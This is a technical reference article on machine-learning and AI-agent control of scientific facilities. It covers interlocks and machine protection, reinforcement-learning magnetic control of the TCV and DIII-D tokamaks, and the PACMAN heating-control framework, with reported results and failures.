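# Machine-learning control of accelerators, tokamaks, beamlines and automated laboratories

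## Control systems, interlocks and three kinds of automated operator

Machine-learning control of a scientific facility means letting software that has learned from data or runs on a language model set the equipment. The software may choose the current in a magnet, the power of a heating beam, the position of a sample or the next experiment to run. Engineers have automated parts of this work for decades with conventional feedback loops and scripts. The newer software makes more of the decisions and acts through the same control systems as the human operators.

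A particle accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and steers them with magnets. In a synchrotron light source, a common type, electrons circulate in a ring and give off X-rays where magnets bend their path. Mistakes there mostly result in lost time. According to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, any beam interruption at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, delays dozens of experiments by at least 30 minutes and possibly several hours. At the largest machines, mistakes can also destroy equipment. Each of the two proton beams in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, stores 362 megajoules at its nominal intensity, according to *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017). *Machine Protection* (2016) estimates that one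 accident to a vital part could halt such a machine for years.

A tokamak uses a ring-shaped magnetic field to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to separate into charged particles, with the aim of producing power from nuclear fusion. Some instabilities in the plasma grow within milliseconds. If control is lost, the plasma can collapse against the wall, which ends the experiment and may damage the vessel.

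An X-ray beamline carries X-rays from a light source through shutters, mirrors and motorised stages to a sample, and a detector records what comes out. A mistake can burn the sample, drive a motor into the detector, or waste hours of beam time that a visiting team waited months to get.

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software chooses the next one. Errors waste materials and days of machine time, and some of the chemicals are dangerous. An unnoticed wrong result can do more harm than a broken robot, because later experiments build on it.

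### The control stack

The hardware's physical limits form the lowest layer of protection. A power supply can deliver only so much current, and a mechanical stop ends a motor's travel regardless of the software's commands. The LHC depends on such passive protection against its fastest failures. A proton circles the ring in 88.9 microseconds, and some faults during injection or extraction cause damage before any detector could react, so absorber blocks must already be in place to intercept the beam.

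An interlock is a mechanism, independent of the controller, that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition is violated. Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that an interlock changes what the machine can do next, whereas an alarm gives people information. On an accelerator, interlocks usually act through a beam permit, a signal that must be present for the machine to run beam. At the LHC, many subsystems contribute to the permit, including the beam-loss monitors, the magnet circuits and the beam dump. Their inputs are combined with a logical AND, so if any required input drops out, the machine extracts the beam.

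An interlock has to act as fast as the failure it guards against. At PIP2IT, a test accelerator at Fermilab, a device near the particle source cut the beam 150 nanoseconds after its permit disappeared (*Experience With Machine Protection Systems At PIP2IT*, 2022). At the compact energy-recovery linac (cERL) of KEK, the Japanese accelerator laboratory, interlock response times range from about 10 microseconds to about 10 milliseconds (Obina, *cERL Operation*, 2022).

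Feedback loops form the layer above the interlocks. A feedback loop repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, which keeps the beam on its orbit or the plasma in place. Loops are often stacked. For example, one program sets how much heating the plasma should get, another converts that into on and off times for each heating beam, and a third calculates the voltages.

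People and programs access the equipment through process variables (PVs). A PV is a named value, such as a magnet's current, that a client can read and, with permission, write. Many accelerators and beamlines expose their PVs through EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. The EPICS developer's guide describes three physical parts: input/output controllers, which hold a database of the values and communicate with the devices; operator interfaces, which are workstations where people view and enter values; and the network between them. The Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 PVs.

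The operator screens at the top are one of several clients. Writes from a screen, a script and an AI agent can all arrive as the same network request, so the control system does not inherently apply stricter checks to an agent than to a person. EPICS has access rules, but its documentation describes them only as "basic protection against unintended manipulation".

### Protecting the machine and protecting people

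Facilities keep two protection systems separate. The machine protection system consists of the interlocks that guard equipment, and the personnel protection system guards people, above all against radiation. The *Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025), a plan for a new electron-positron collider, sets out the personnel system's two basic rules: nobody enters a zone where the machine is producing radiation, and the machine produces no radiation while anyone is inside.

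Protecting people and protecting the machine can conflict. At the LHC, the personnel protection system does not depend on machine protection, and its designers accepted that saving a person may mean sacrificing the accelerator, according to *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (2016). A system that had to balance both aims might respond too late.

Both are also separate from the controller, because if the same computer runs and protects the equipment, one fault can remove control and protection together. Carrone (2016) adds in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* that hardware wears out at measurable rates, whereas software faults come from design. Software's reliability therefore can't be calculated from the failure rates of parts, and testing it to high confidence would take impracticably long. This argument is stronger for a neural network, because its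 behaviour is harder to inspect than that of ordinary code.

A second copy of the controller does not help either. Carrone's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its backup guidance unit ran the same software as the active unit and failed on the same calculation 72 milliseconds before it.

Protection equipment can fail, so engineers build it to trip when it loses power or signal. A cut cable therefore stops the beam, just as a withdrawn permit would. This design also causes false trips, which interrupt experiments. When there are too many, Sakharov recommends improving the diagnostics and thresholds without ever weakening the protection requirement.

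Even an independent interlock can fail if it does not read the equipment's actual state, as a 2022 accident at cERL showed. The accelerator runs either in short bursts or continuously, and the screens that image the beam survive only the bursts. A machine-mode system therefore forbids continuous beam while a screen is in place. In the early years a laser expert switched the beam pattern by hand, and the system did not verify the change. In 2019 the staff added a remote switch for convenience but mistakenly left the machine-mode system with no way to read the laser's actual state. On 28 February 2022 the mode flag showed bursts while the laser was still set to continuous. The system granted permission, an operator opened the shutter, and a beam of up to 700 watts made a hole in a screen. A separate vacuum interlock closed the shutter after 0.4 seconds.

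Obina insists that this was not an operator error. The interlock had been adequate for the old way of working, and nobody changed it, but a new control path made it inadequate. Connecting an AI system to an old machine adds the same kind of control path.

### One bad command

Suppose a language-model agent wants to raise a steering magnet from 0.5 to 0.6, in whatever units the magnet uses, and sends 60. The highest allowed value is 10. (The numbers come from a 2002 message on the EPICS developers' mailing list, where the culprit was a person typing.)

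The tool server, the program that offers the agent a fixed list of actions and carries them out, should reject the command. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, recommends putting hard limits in firmware or the control layer where possible, and otherwise in ordinary deterministic code inside the tool. It recommends treating the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller", so an instruction in the agent's prompt does not count as a limit. Where the facility requires approval for every write, an operator may also notice the 60.

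If both checks fail to stop the request, it reaches the network, where Du and colleagues recommend a gateway that lets agents read a chosen set of PVs and write to only a few. If the gateway doesn't allow writes to this magnet, it blocks the command, and no change to the agent's code can alter that.

If the magnet is on the list, the value reaches its EPICS record. According to the EPICS manual page *Analog Output Record (ao)*, the record first clips the value to its upper and lower limits, if these are set. It then applies a rate limit, if there is one, so that the output moves only part of the way each time the record updates. The entry of 60 therefore becomes 10, twenty times the starting value, and the magnet goes there at once or in steps. The option requested in the 2002 message would instead reject the entry and leave the value at 0.5.

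Machine protection checks the magnet separately. At the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which treats cancer patients with protons, the machine protection system has upper and lower current limits for magnets along the beamline that depend on which treatment room has requested beam. A violation switches the beam off through a separate interface, as *Therapy Control and Patient Safety for Proton Therapy* (2018) describes. If 10 is also within those limits, the beam bends off course, the loss monitors detect stray particles, and the beam permit drops.

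If the agent had sent 6, the value would have passed every range check, because range checks catch only impossible values and most wrong values are possible. Sakharov argues more broadly that thresholds on single variables cannot in general define safety, because safety also depends on combinations of settings and on the route from one state to another. At cERL, the screen, the shutter and the continuous laser were each in a legitimate state, but the combination was unsafe. The list of foreseen failures can also be incomplete. When an electrical fault tore open part of the LHC in September 2008, helium poured into the tunnel much faster than in the worst case of the earlier risk analysis.

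### What each automated operator sees and does

A reinforcement-learning (RL) controller learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulator, before it runs on the machine. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Its inputs are the electron temperature across the plasma, the twist of the magnetic field and the present state of the heating systems. Its outputs are the power of the particle beams aimed at the centre, of those aimed off-centre, and of the microwaves. The calculation takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the controller issues new commands every 50 milliseconds. Controllers that steer a tokamak's magnets have only a fraction of a millisecond between commands. No person can approve decisions that quickly, so people have to set the limits beforehand.

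A Bayesian optimizer works more slowly and with much less information. It records the settings it has tried and the score each one earned. From these it builds a model of how settings affect the score, including the uncertainty, and picks the next setting to try. At cERL one such optimizer adjusted four focusing magnets to shrink the beam's spot on a screen; others tuned the accelerator for more laser light, typically in about 50 steps. Each step has to wait for the magnets to settle and for a measurement, which gives an operator time to watch and intervene. The method is inherently risky because the optimizer learns by trying settings whose results are not yet known. In 2022 Obina still listed optimization under safety constraints as a topic for the future.

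A language-model agent plans a task and acts by calling software tools. The one at the Advanced Light Source takes a written request, looks up the relevant PVs and past measurements, and produces a plan and then Python code. Hellert and colleagues used it to measure how the beam's size changed as certain magnets opened and closed. The measurement covered 30 positions in each direction and took about an hour. The agent made few decisions in that hour, but one approved script moved each device about sixty times, so an operator who approves a script approves everything it will do.

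The RL controller at DIII-D can only change three powers, whereas an agent can do whatever its tools allow, in any order. The first thing to find out about an agent is therefore its permission scope, meaning the actions, devices, values and budgets it may use. A written scope offers little protection unless something outside the agent enforces it.

Handover means passing control between a machine-learning system and a person or conventional controller, in either direction. The danger is that two parties command the same device at once. The Swiss proton centre avoids this with what it calls mastership, which gives one treatment room at a time exclusive control of the beamline all the way back to the accelerator. Du and colleagues ask for a similar lock on instruments that agents use. The lock should record who holds it, expire safely if the holder crashes, and let an operator take over at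 any moment.

A system fails closed when it refuses an action, or moves to a safe state, because a check has failed or information is missing. The safe state is usually obvious for an accelerator, since operators can do without beam for half an hour, but it is harder to identify for a tokamak. The DIII-D software issues no command when a controller's essential input is faulty or when two controllers disagree about the same device. Rothstein and colleagues concede that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, because the plasma keeps changing in the meantime. They suggest that later versions could ramp the plasma down safely instead.

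Four questions therefore apply to every automated operator, fast or slow. What may it change, and what enforces those limits? What stops it when it goes wrong, and does that mechanism share any parts with the controller? Who takes over, at what signal, and do they have time? What has gone wrong so far? The last answer should include near misses as well as damage, because a near miss can show that the margin was thinner than anyone had assumed.

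## Neural networks that steer a tokamak's magnets at TCV and DIII-D

Tokamak operators hold and shape a plasma by changing the voltages on the magnet coils around the vessel. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. Once it drifts up or down, the drift accelerates until the plasma hits the wall, unless the coils push it back in time. Physicists call the sudden loss of a plasma a disruption.

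Conventional magnetic control uses several programs. Engineers calculate the coil currents for a plasma shape in advance, then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's height, radial position and current, and usually another to correct its shape. No sensor measures the plasma's boundary directly, so another program estimates it from magnetic readings during the shot. This method usually works well, but each new shape requires a lot of new design work.

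In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, replaced these programs with one neural network. They ran it on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine whose vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Felici, a physicist on the project, calls it the first use of RL for feedback control on a tokamak (Felici 2022). An earlier RL system had produced control signals in advance for the Korean tokamak KSTAR, without reacting to the plasma.

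### What the TCV network could change

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) gave the network 92 measurements: 34 of magnetic flux from wire loops, 38 of the local magnetic field from small probes, the currents in 19 coils, and the difference between two of those currents. The network output a voltage for each of the 19 coils ten thousand times a second. Other software took up half of each cycle, which left the network 50 microseconds to calculate. The team therefore kept it small, at about 266,000 parameters, and tested its timing before putting it on the machine.

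The network could control all 19 coils but not the heating, and the team set its targets. They put the desired plasma shapes and currents in a schedule and compiled it into the same program as the network, so the schedule could not change during a shot.

### Training, and why it stayed in the simulator

The team trained the network in a simulator, FGE, which calculates the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, along with the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. The training software added random variation to the voltages, scored the results and adjusted the network to favour voltages that scored better. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

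Each objective, such as the plasma current or the position of the boundary, earned a score between 0 and 1 depending on its error. A formula then combined the scores into one reward. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, the follow-up to the first TCV experiment, write it as:

R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ e^(α rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(α rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the score for one objective, wᵢ is its importance, and α is a negative number that makes low scores count for more. If two equally important objectives score 0.9 and 0.3 and α is −5, the reward is 0.33, compared with a plain average of 0.6. The controller therefore gains little from perfecting an easy objective while neglecting a hard one.

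Degrave and colleagues ended a training episode with a large penalty whenever it reached certain states. This taught the controller operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, and kept it out of regions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. For other problems they adjusted the reward. TCV's power supplies, for example, can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, so the team penalised currents near zero. The controller learned to cross zero quickly with a high voltage.

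Two sets of coils, called the ohmic coils, normally drive the current in the plasma. The original reward did not encourage the controller to keep their currents similar, and in training it tended to use other coils for part of the job. This worked, but it put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team added a reward term for similar ohmic coil currents in later shots.

These rewards and terminations are used only in training. On the machine, the network only converts measurements into voltages. It will probably keep coil currents within the limits it learned when conditions resemble those in training, but unlike an interlock, it does not compare the currents with those limits.

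The network explored only in simulation, partly because a network repeatedly loses the plasma early in training. EUROfusion's *EPFL and DeepMind use AI to control plasmas for nuclear fusion* explains that the Swiss researchers test any control settings in simulation first, since badly chosen voltages could send the plasma into the vessel wall. The real machine also produces data too slowly, with only one or two seconds of plasma per shot. Degrave and colleagues considered training on records of old TCV shots but doubted that these were varied enough, and there may be no records for a new plasma shape. Collecting new data would require a controller that could already hold the plasma.

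Because it trained in a simulator, the network learned physics that differs somewhat from TCV's. To compensate, the team varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between episodes without giving the network the values, and added realistic sensor noise and delays. Before a real shot, they switched off the random variation in the voltages and froze the network.

### One shot, from formation to shutdown

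TCV's conventional controller forms the plasma and holds it in place. At a preset time, 0.0872 seconds into the shot in the main 2022 demonstration, the control system switches control of the coils to the network. Degrave and colleagues mention no test of whether the plasma resembles the simulated starting state.

In that demonstration, which took about a second, the network first steadied the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes, then raised it to 150 kiloamperes and stretched the plasma vertically. It then moved the plasma 10 centimetres and diverted it, which means lifting it off the wall so that the magnetic field alone sets its edge. Finally, it returned the plasma to its starting condition and lowered the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown. A video from DeepMind (2022), filmed from inside the vessel, shows a plasma going through such a sequence.

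If the network fails, the plasma can disrupt, ending the shot early. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock system. They describe no such fallback on TCV, although suitable software existed. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) presents a supervisor, tested on TCV, that monitors for abnormal events and switches between normal, backup, shutdown and disruption-mitigation modes, but Degrave and colleagues do not report whether it was active in their shots. The protections they document outside the network are the conventional start and the fixed length of the shot.

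The team thought a reasonable goal was to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 2 centimetres of its own. The errors below are root-mean-square averages from the real machine.

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Main demonstration | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall plasma (elongation 1.9) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
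| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake (exhaust spread over several points on the wall) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The network also held two separate plasmas, which the team calls droplets, in the vessel at once for the full 200-millisecond target. All the shapes in the table met the team's aim. The program that reconstructs the boundary after a shot is accurate only to about a centimetre, so the smallest boundary errors are within the measurement's uncertainty. More importantly, Degrave and colleagues don't report how many plasmas were lost or how many attempts failed. The table shows that the method can produce difficult shapes, but a facility deciding whether to rely on it would also need to know how often it fails.

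### Better in simulation, less so on the machine

Tracey and colleagues aimed to fix three weaknesses in the 2022 method. It was hard to design a reward that was both easy to learn from and strict about accuracy, the plasma current settled slightly off its target, and training was slow.

The accuracy problem arose partly because the original reward gave full marks once the boundary was within half a centimetre of its target, so reducing the error further earned nothing. When the team gave full marks only for zero error, the average simulated error in a simple holding task fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. The stricter reward worked poorly on the harder snowflake shape because early attempts scored almost nothing, which left the training software without a signal for which changes would help. Training with the lenient reward first and the strict one afterwards avoided this and cut the error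 in the snowflake's X-points, where the magnetic field lines cross, by 57% in simulation.

To reduce the offset in the current, the team gave the network the average error so far as an extra input. Conventional controllers correct steady errors in much the same way. The offset shrank considerably in simulation. A one-second shot takes about five hours to simulate, so the team also started some copies of the simulator partway through the shot to train on the later stages separately. This cut training time for the main demonstration task from about 40 hours to 10.

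The team then tested several of the improvements on TCV. For the holding task, the boundary errors were:

| Controller | Simulation (cm) | TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Retrained with updated software | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Retrained with the stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. With only one real shot per controller, chance may explain some of the difference. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance in that shot was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned controller performed worse under those conditions. They conclude that improving the simulator score further would bring little benefit for this task.

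In the snowflake test, shot 77505, the network brought the two X-points to within 6.7 centimetres of each other, as planned. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, control jumped back and forth between the X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The average X-point error was still lower than in the comparable earlier shot, at 1.74 centimetres against 3.66. That average covers only the time before control failed, so a controller can score well on it and still lose the plasma. The disruption did not disable TCV, and the team reports later shots with the same kind of controller.

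One possible way to narrow the gap is to learn a simulator from a machine's own records. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Magnetic Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from past shots of the Chinese tokamak HL-3. Training a controller in it took 22 minutes on a single graphics card, and the controller then ran the real plasma for 400 milliseconds. But such a simulator is limited to what the records cover. A version built from shots at 300 to 600 kiloamperes was off by about 150 kiloamperes when the team applied it to a 700-kiloampere shot. A few shots at the higher current corrected most of the error.

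### Raw signals to coil commands at DIII-D

Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, applied the approach to the larger DIII-D tokamak. DIII-D's standard system estimates the plasma's boundary and corrects its shape 4,000 times a second, while a separate loop steadies its vertical position 20,000 times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced the shape loop with a network that takes raw signals from the magnetic sensors and the coil currents and issues 18 commands every 250 microseconds. Each command sets the share of the supply voltage that a chopper, an electronic switch, applies to a coil. The commands are capped at 100%, so the network cannot set a voltage higher than the supply can provide.

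The company trained the controllers in its own simulator, NSFsim, starting from plasma states it had reconstructed from real DIII-D shots. An episode ended if the plasma's shape strayed more than 16 centimetres from the target.

On the machine, the network took over during a shot, after the standard controller had formed and shaped the plasma. The team used the tail end of shots to avoid disturbing other scientists' experiments. In the first test, the network had control for half a second while the conventional vertical loop stayed on. The next test lasted three seconds, three times as long as any training episode, and the team switched the vertical loop off partway through with no change in the quality of control. This order was sensible because it kept the fast loop as a backup until the team had seen that the network could hold the shape.

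In the three-second shot, the plasma had more heating than in training and the network drove 15% less total current through the coils, so the plasma swelled and its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues then changed the training to use measured temperature and density profiles. The later controllers kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre, with no visible reaction to changes in heating. In most of 11 real shots, the better controller's average boundary error was below 1.2 centimetres, though the X-point's height was typically off by about 4 centimetres. These statistics use only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so they leave out the disturbance just after the handover. The paper does not report the number of lost plasmas or describe an automatic fallback.

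Each controller also works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, and DIII-D's staff can change the wiring between shots. The network receives no signal that identifies the arrangement, so people or other software must make sure the right controller is loaded. The accident at cERL began with a similar dependence on a setting that the protection system could not read.

### A controller for missing sensors

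Magnetic sensors break, but the earlier networks were designed for a complete set. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for DIII-D that can work with some sensors missing. When a simulated episode began, each of 114 sensors had a 30% chance of dropping out, and the software replaced any missing signal with an average value. The network received no information about which sensors were missing. The target shape also switched every quarter of a second to another of 120 taken from real DIII-D shots, so the controller learned to follow changing targets.

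The headline mean shape error of 2.01 centimetres was measured in simulation, on a single shape held out of training. For four extreme shapes, the simulated error was between 3.5 and 5.2 centimetres. When the team simulated the actual pattern of broken sensors at DIII-D, 33 out of 114, the average error over the 120 shapes was 4.1 centimetres. A controller trained for exactly that pattern had an average error of 3.4 centimetres. Raising the dropout rate in training to 50% lowered the average error slightly but did not make the controller safer, because for some shapes the plasma fell back against the wall.

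The network has been tested in two shots on the real machine, with shape errors between 2.6 and 3.4 centimetres. In one of them the X-point was off by 6.9 centimetres, compared with 2.8 or less in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. The conventional software has been calibrated to absorb such an offset, but a network that works from raw signals is not exposed to it until it runs on the machine. When the team ran both controllers in the same simulator, the conventional one held the shape more accurately in every test. The network's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors.

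That tolerance has a limit that matters for safety, because staff at DIII-D identify the broken sensors before the shot and the list stays fixed until the end. The team leaves handling a sensor that fails mid-shot to future work. They present the single network's ability to cope "without backup controllers or mode-switching logic" as a merit. This removes some complicated software, but it also removes a second controller that could take over if the first one failed. The network also produces its own estimate of the plasma's boundary, which agreed with the standard reconstruction to within 1.5 centimetres on the two real shots. Operators could use this estimate to see what the network is responding to. As a safety check, however, it has the same weakness as Ariane's backup computer, because the estimate and the commands come from the same network and sensors.

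### Short shots and long pulses

Much of the safety in these experiments comes from limiting when, and for how long, the network has control. The conventional controller first delivers a plasma close to the ones in training, and the network then controls the coils for about a second, or at most three in the DIII-D test described above. Small errors have little time to build up, which matters because the boundary error in the TCV shot with the stricter reward started low and grew during the shot. Control returns to people when the shot ends, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault, and they can study the record before deciding whether to run the network again.

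None of this prevents a disruption, as shot 77505 showed. The timetable works as a safeguard because the machine can survive losing a plasma, but larger machines are less able to. *Towards Control of Steady State Plasma on Tore Supra* (2007), about a French tokamak built for long pulses, reports disruption forces of up to a hundred tons and beams of fast electrons. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020) warns that in a pilot power plant, any deterioration in control could seriously damage the inside of the machine. The plant would also have fewer sensors, because many cannot survive the conditions inside, and it would have to run near its limits to produce enough power.

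A long pulse also lacks the other benefits of a short one. The plasma has time to drift away from the training conditions, sensors have time to fail, and the scheduled end is far off. Stopping early is also risky, because lowering the current typically pushes the plasma closer to several kinds of instability.

Developers are also extending the networks to the start of the shot, which the conventional controller has handled so far. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to take a small, newly formed plasma up to full current in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. It diverted the plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated scenarios and held it to the end in 58%. In the highest range of currents, only 28% lasted to the end, though the team believes some of those targets are physically unattainable.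 The controller is meant for designing shots offline, and at these rates it could not replace the conventional start on a real machine.

Subbotin and colleagues propose a different basis for safety in a power plant. The range of plasma conditions used in training would define the operating envelope, and anything outside it would count as a failure and activate machine protection. A plant would run only a few kinds of plasma, so this envelope would be easier to define. But the protection system would still have to shut down the plasma. On Tore Supra, the response to an approaching disruption is to inject gas and cut the heating and fuelling, while the magnetic controller keeps the plasma in position until its current is gone. If the network controlling the magnets has failed, that response needs a second controller that can take over the coils within milliseconds.

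## Layered AI control of heating and stability at DIII-D

Researchers at DIII-D also use machine learning to control the plasma's heating. A change in heating takes roughly 100 milliseconds to alter the plasma, whereas a network that sets coil voltages must act within a fraction of a millisecond. Software therefore has time to check a heating request before it reaches the equipment.

Until recently, most machine-learning controllers for tokamaks were stand-alone demonstrations. Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built a common framework, PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), which runs many models inside DIII-D's plasma control system and applies the same checks to all of them. Its controllers mainly use two heating systems, neutral beams and gyrotrons. Neutral beams fire fast atoms into the plasma. Gyrotrons produce microwaves that movable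 mirrors can aim at a thin layer of the plasma, to heat it or drive an electric current there.

### Tearing modes and the 2024 controller

Much of this work aims to prevent tearing modes, the leading cause of disruptions. The magnetic field lines in a tokamak lie on nested surfaces. Each surface has a safety factor, q, which is the number of times a field line circles the ring the long way for each turn the short way. Where q is 2, a line closes on itself after two long turns. The plasma's electrical resistance lets field lines break and reconnect there, creating separate loops called magnetic islands. Islands let heat escape, and if they stop rotating and lock to the wall, the plasma can disrupt.

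The classical theory predicts growth from the stability index

Δ′ = [(1/ψ) dψ/dx], evaluated as the jump from x = 0− to x = 0+

where ψ is the magnetic flux and x is the distance from the surface. An island grows if Δ′ is positive. In hot plasmas it can also grow when Δ′ is negative, because the plasma's pressure drives part of the current, and an island weakens that part. Microwaves aimed at the q = 2 surface can replace the missing current. Doing this all the time works, but *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* calls it restrictive and wasteful of heating power. Waiting for the mode to appear is worse, since it is hard to remove by then. The physics simulations that could predict it are too slow to run during a shot, so the Princeton group turned to learned predictors.

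An earlier controller based on such a predictor adjusted only the beam power, using a simple switching rule. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used RL instead in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. Their controller took in five profiles of the plasma, including temperature, density and pressure, and chose the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half (how D-shaped it is). Existing software converted these choices into coil currents and the power of each of eight beams.

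For training, the team used a second network that had learned from past DIII-D shots. Given a plasma and a proposed action, it predicted the normalised pressure, β_N, and a "tearability" T between 0 and 1, both 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was:

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

With the threshold k at 0.5, the controller receives a reward of 2 for a plasma with a pressure of 2 and a tearability of 0.4, but −0.1 if the tearability is 0.6. It therefore learned to raise the pressure only while the predicted risk stayed below the threshold.

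The team tested it under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, where tearing modes are especially dangerous. With a conventional controller holding β_N at 2.3, a tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. RL controllers trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 sustained the plasma until the planned end of the shot's main phase.

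The most cautious controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed to prevent a disruption. It kept the tearability low until 5 seconds into the shot, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The model had forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller requested less beam power, but the power was already at a preset minimum and could not drop further. The team had set that minimum to keep the plasma from falling back into a state that holds heat less well, but had not included it in the training. Seo and colleagues attribute the failure to this limit. They also note that lowering the pressure can itself cause tearing in some conditions, so reducing the power might not have prevented the disruption.

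One other RL-controlled shot disrupted, after DIII-D lost control of the plasma current for reasons unrelated to the AI. Before the team switched to RL control, every shot in the session had disrupted except a deliberately low-pressure one. These results are encouraging, but the session was short. Seo and colleagues' tearability curves are weaker evidence than the plasmas that did not disrupt, because the curves come from the same kind of predictive model that the controller was trained against.

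### PACMAN's four blocks

Data in PACMAN moves in one direction through four blocks. The first gathers measurements and checks them. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* gives three examples of these checks: whether the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, whether a temperature profile is above zero, and whether the latest measurement is too old. The block reports any errors to the models and controllers. Staff can also use these error reports after a shot to see which instruments need attention before the next one.

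The second block holds the models. Each model scales the data in its own way and checks the errors from the input block before it runs. If an essential measurement is missing or stale, the model normally does not run in that cycle. A model's output may be a probability, an estimate of something no instrument measures directly, or a complete set of heating powers.

The controllers in the third block turn these outputs into requests. Some compare a probability with a threshold, and others solve an optimization problem. The controllers also receive the error information and issue no request if one of their inputs has failed.

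Models cannot exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers. If two models or two controllers need to share results, developers have to combine them into one. This restriction prevents a program from stalling while it waits for another, and it would allow all of them to run in parallel later. The drawback is that no controller receives information about another's requests, so a conflict only becomes apparent in the last block.

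When two commands conflict, the output block sends neither and informs the operators. The developers call this approach naive and suggest that one controller could eventually set a base level of beam power while another makes small corrections. They do not specify whether a device holds its last setting or returns to a preprogrammed one when its command is withheld, which matters because the plasma keeps changing.

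Finally, the output block clamps each command between a minimum and a maximum. The clamps cover beam and microwave power, mirror angles, gas valves and the currents in coils that adjust the magnetic field. The developers deliberately duplicated many limits that exist further down in the control system. But PACMAN's clamps run in the same framework as the controllers, so they are not interlocks, and a fault in the framework could affect both.

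### Three levels of authority

The developers divide the control software into three levels and compare each with a group of people in the control room.

| Level | Software | Matching role |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Works out what heating, shape or gas an experiment's goal requires | Experimentalists, who ask for a kind of plasma |
| 2 | Converts a request into instructions for groups of devices, such as on and off times for the beams | Physics operators, who run the experiment on their behalf |
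| 1 | Calculates hardware commands, such as power-supply voltages | Engineers responsible for the equipment |

PACMAN is at Level 3, with the broadest goals but no direct access to the hardware. A Level 2 program can reject its request for total beam power if the request violates a configured limit, much as a physics operator might tell an experimentalist that a plasma can't be achieved. The designers of the control system for NSTX, a tokamak at Princeton, introduced this scheme of levels. DIII-D follows it as a design principle but doesn't enforce it, and some of its programs span two levels.

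A Level 2 program can only apply the limits that someone has configured, whereas a physics operator can also turn down a request because it looks unwise for today's plasma, even if every number is within range.

According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), the whole PACMAN framework typically runs in about 20 milliseconds, so staff choose the controllers, targets and limits before the shot. PACMAN is too slow for the fastest instabilities, such as a plasma drifting vertically into the wall, so other software handles those.

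### Five experiments

The developers describe five uses of PACMAN on the real machine.

| Experiment | What it can change | Calculation time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| RL controller | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 |
| Tearing-mode controller | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 |
| Edge-burst predictor | Nothing directly | 0.2 |
| Fast-particle wave controller | Beam power | 0.65 |
| Profile controller | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 |

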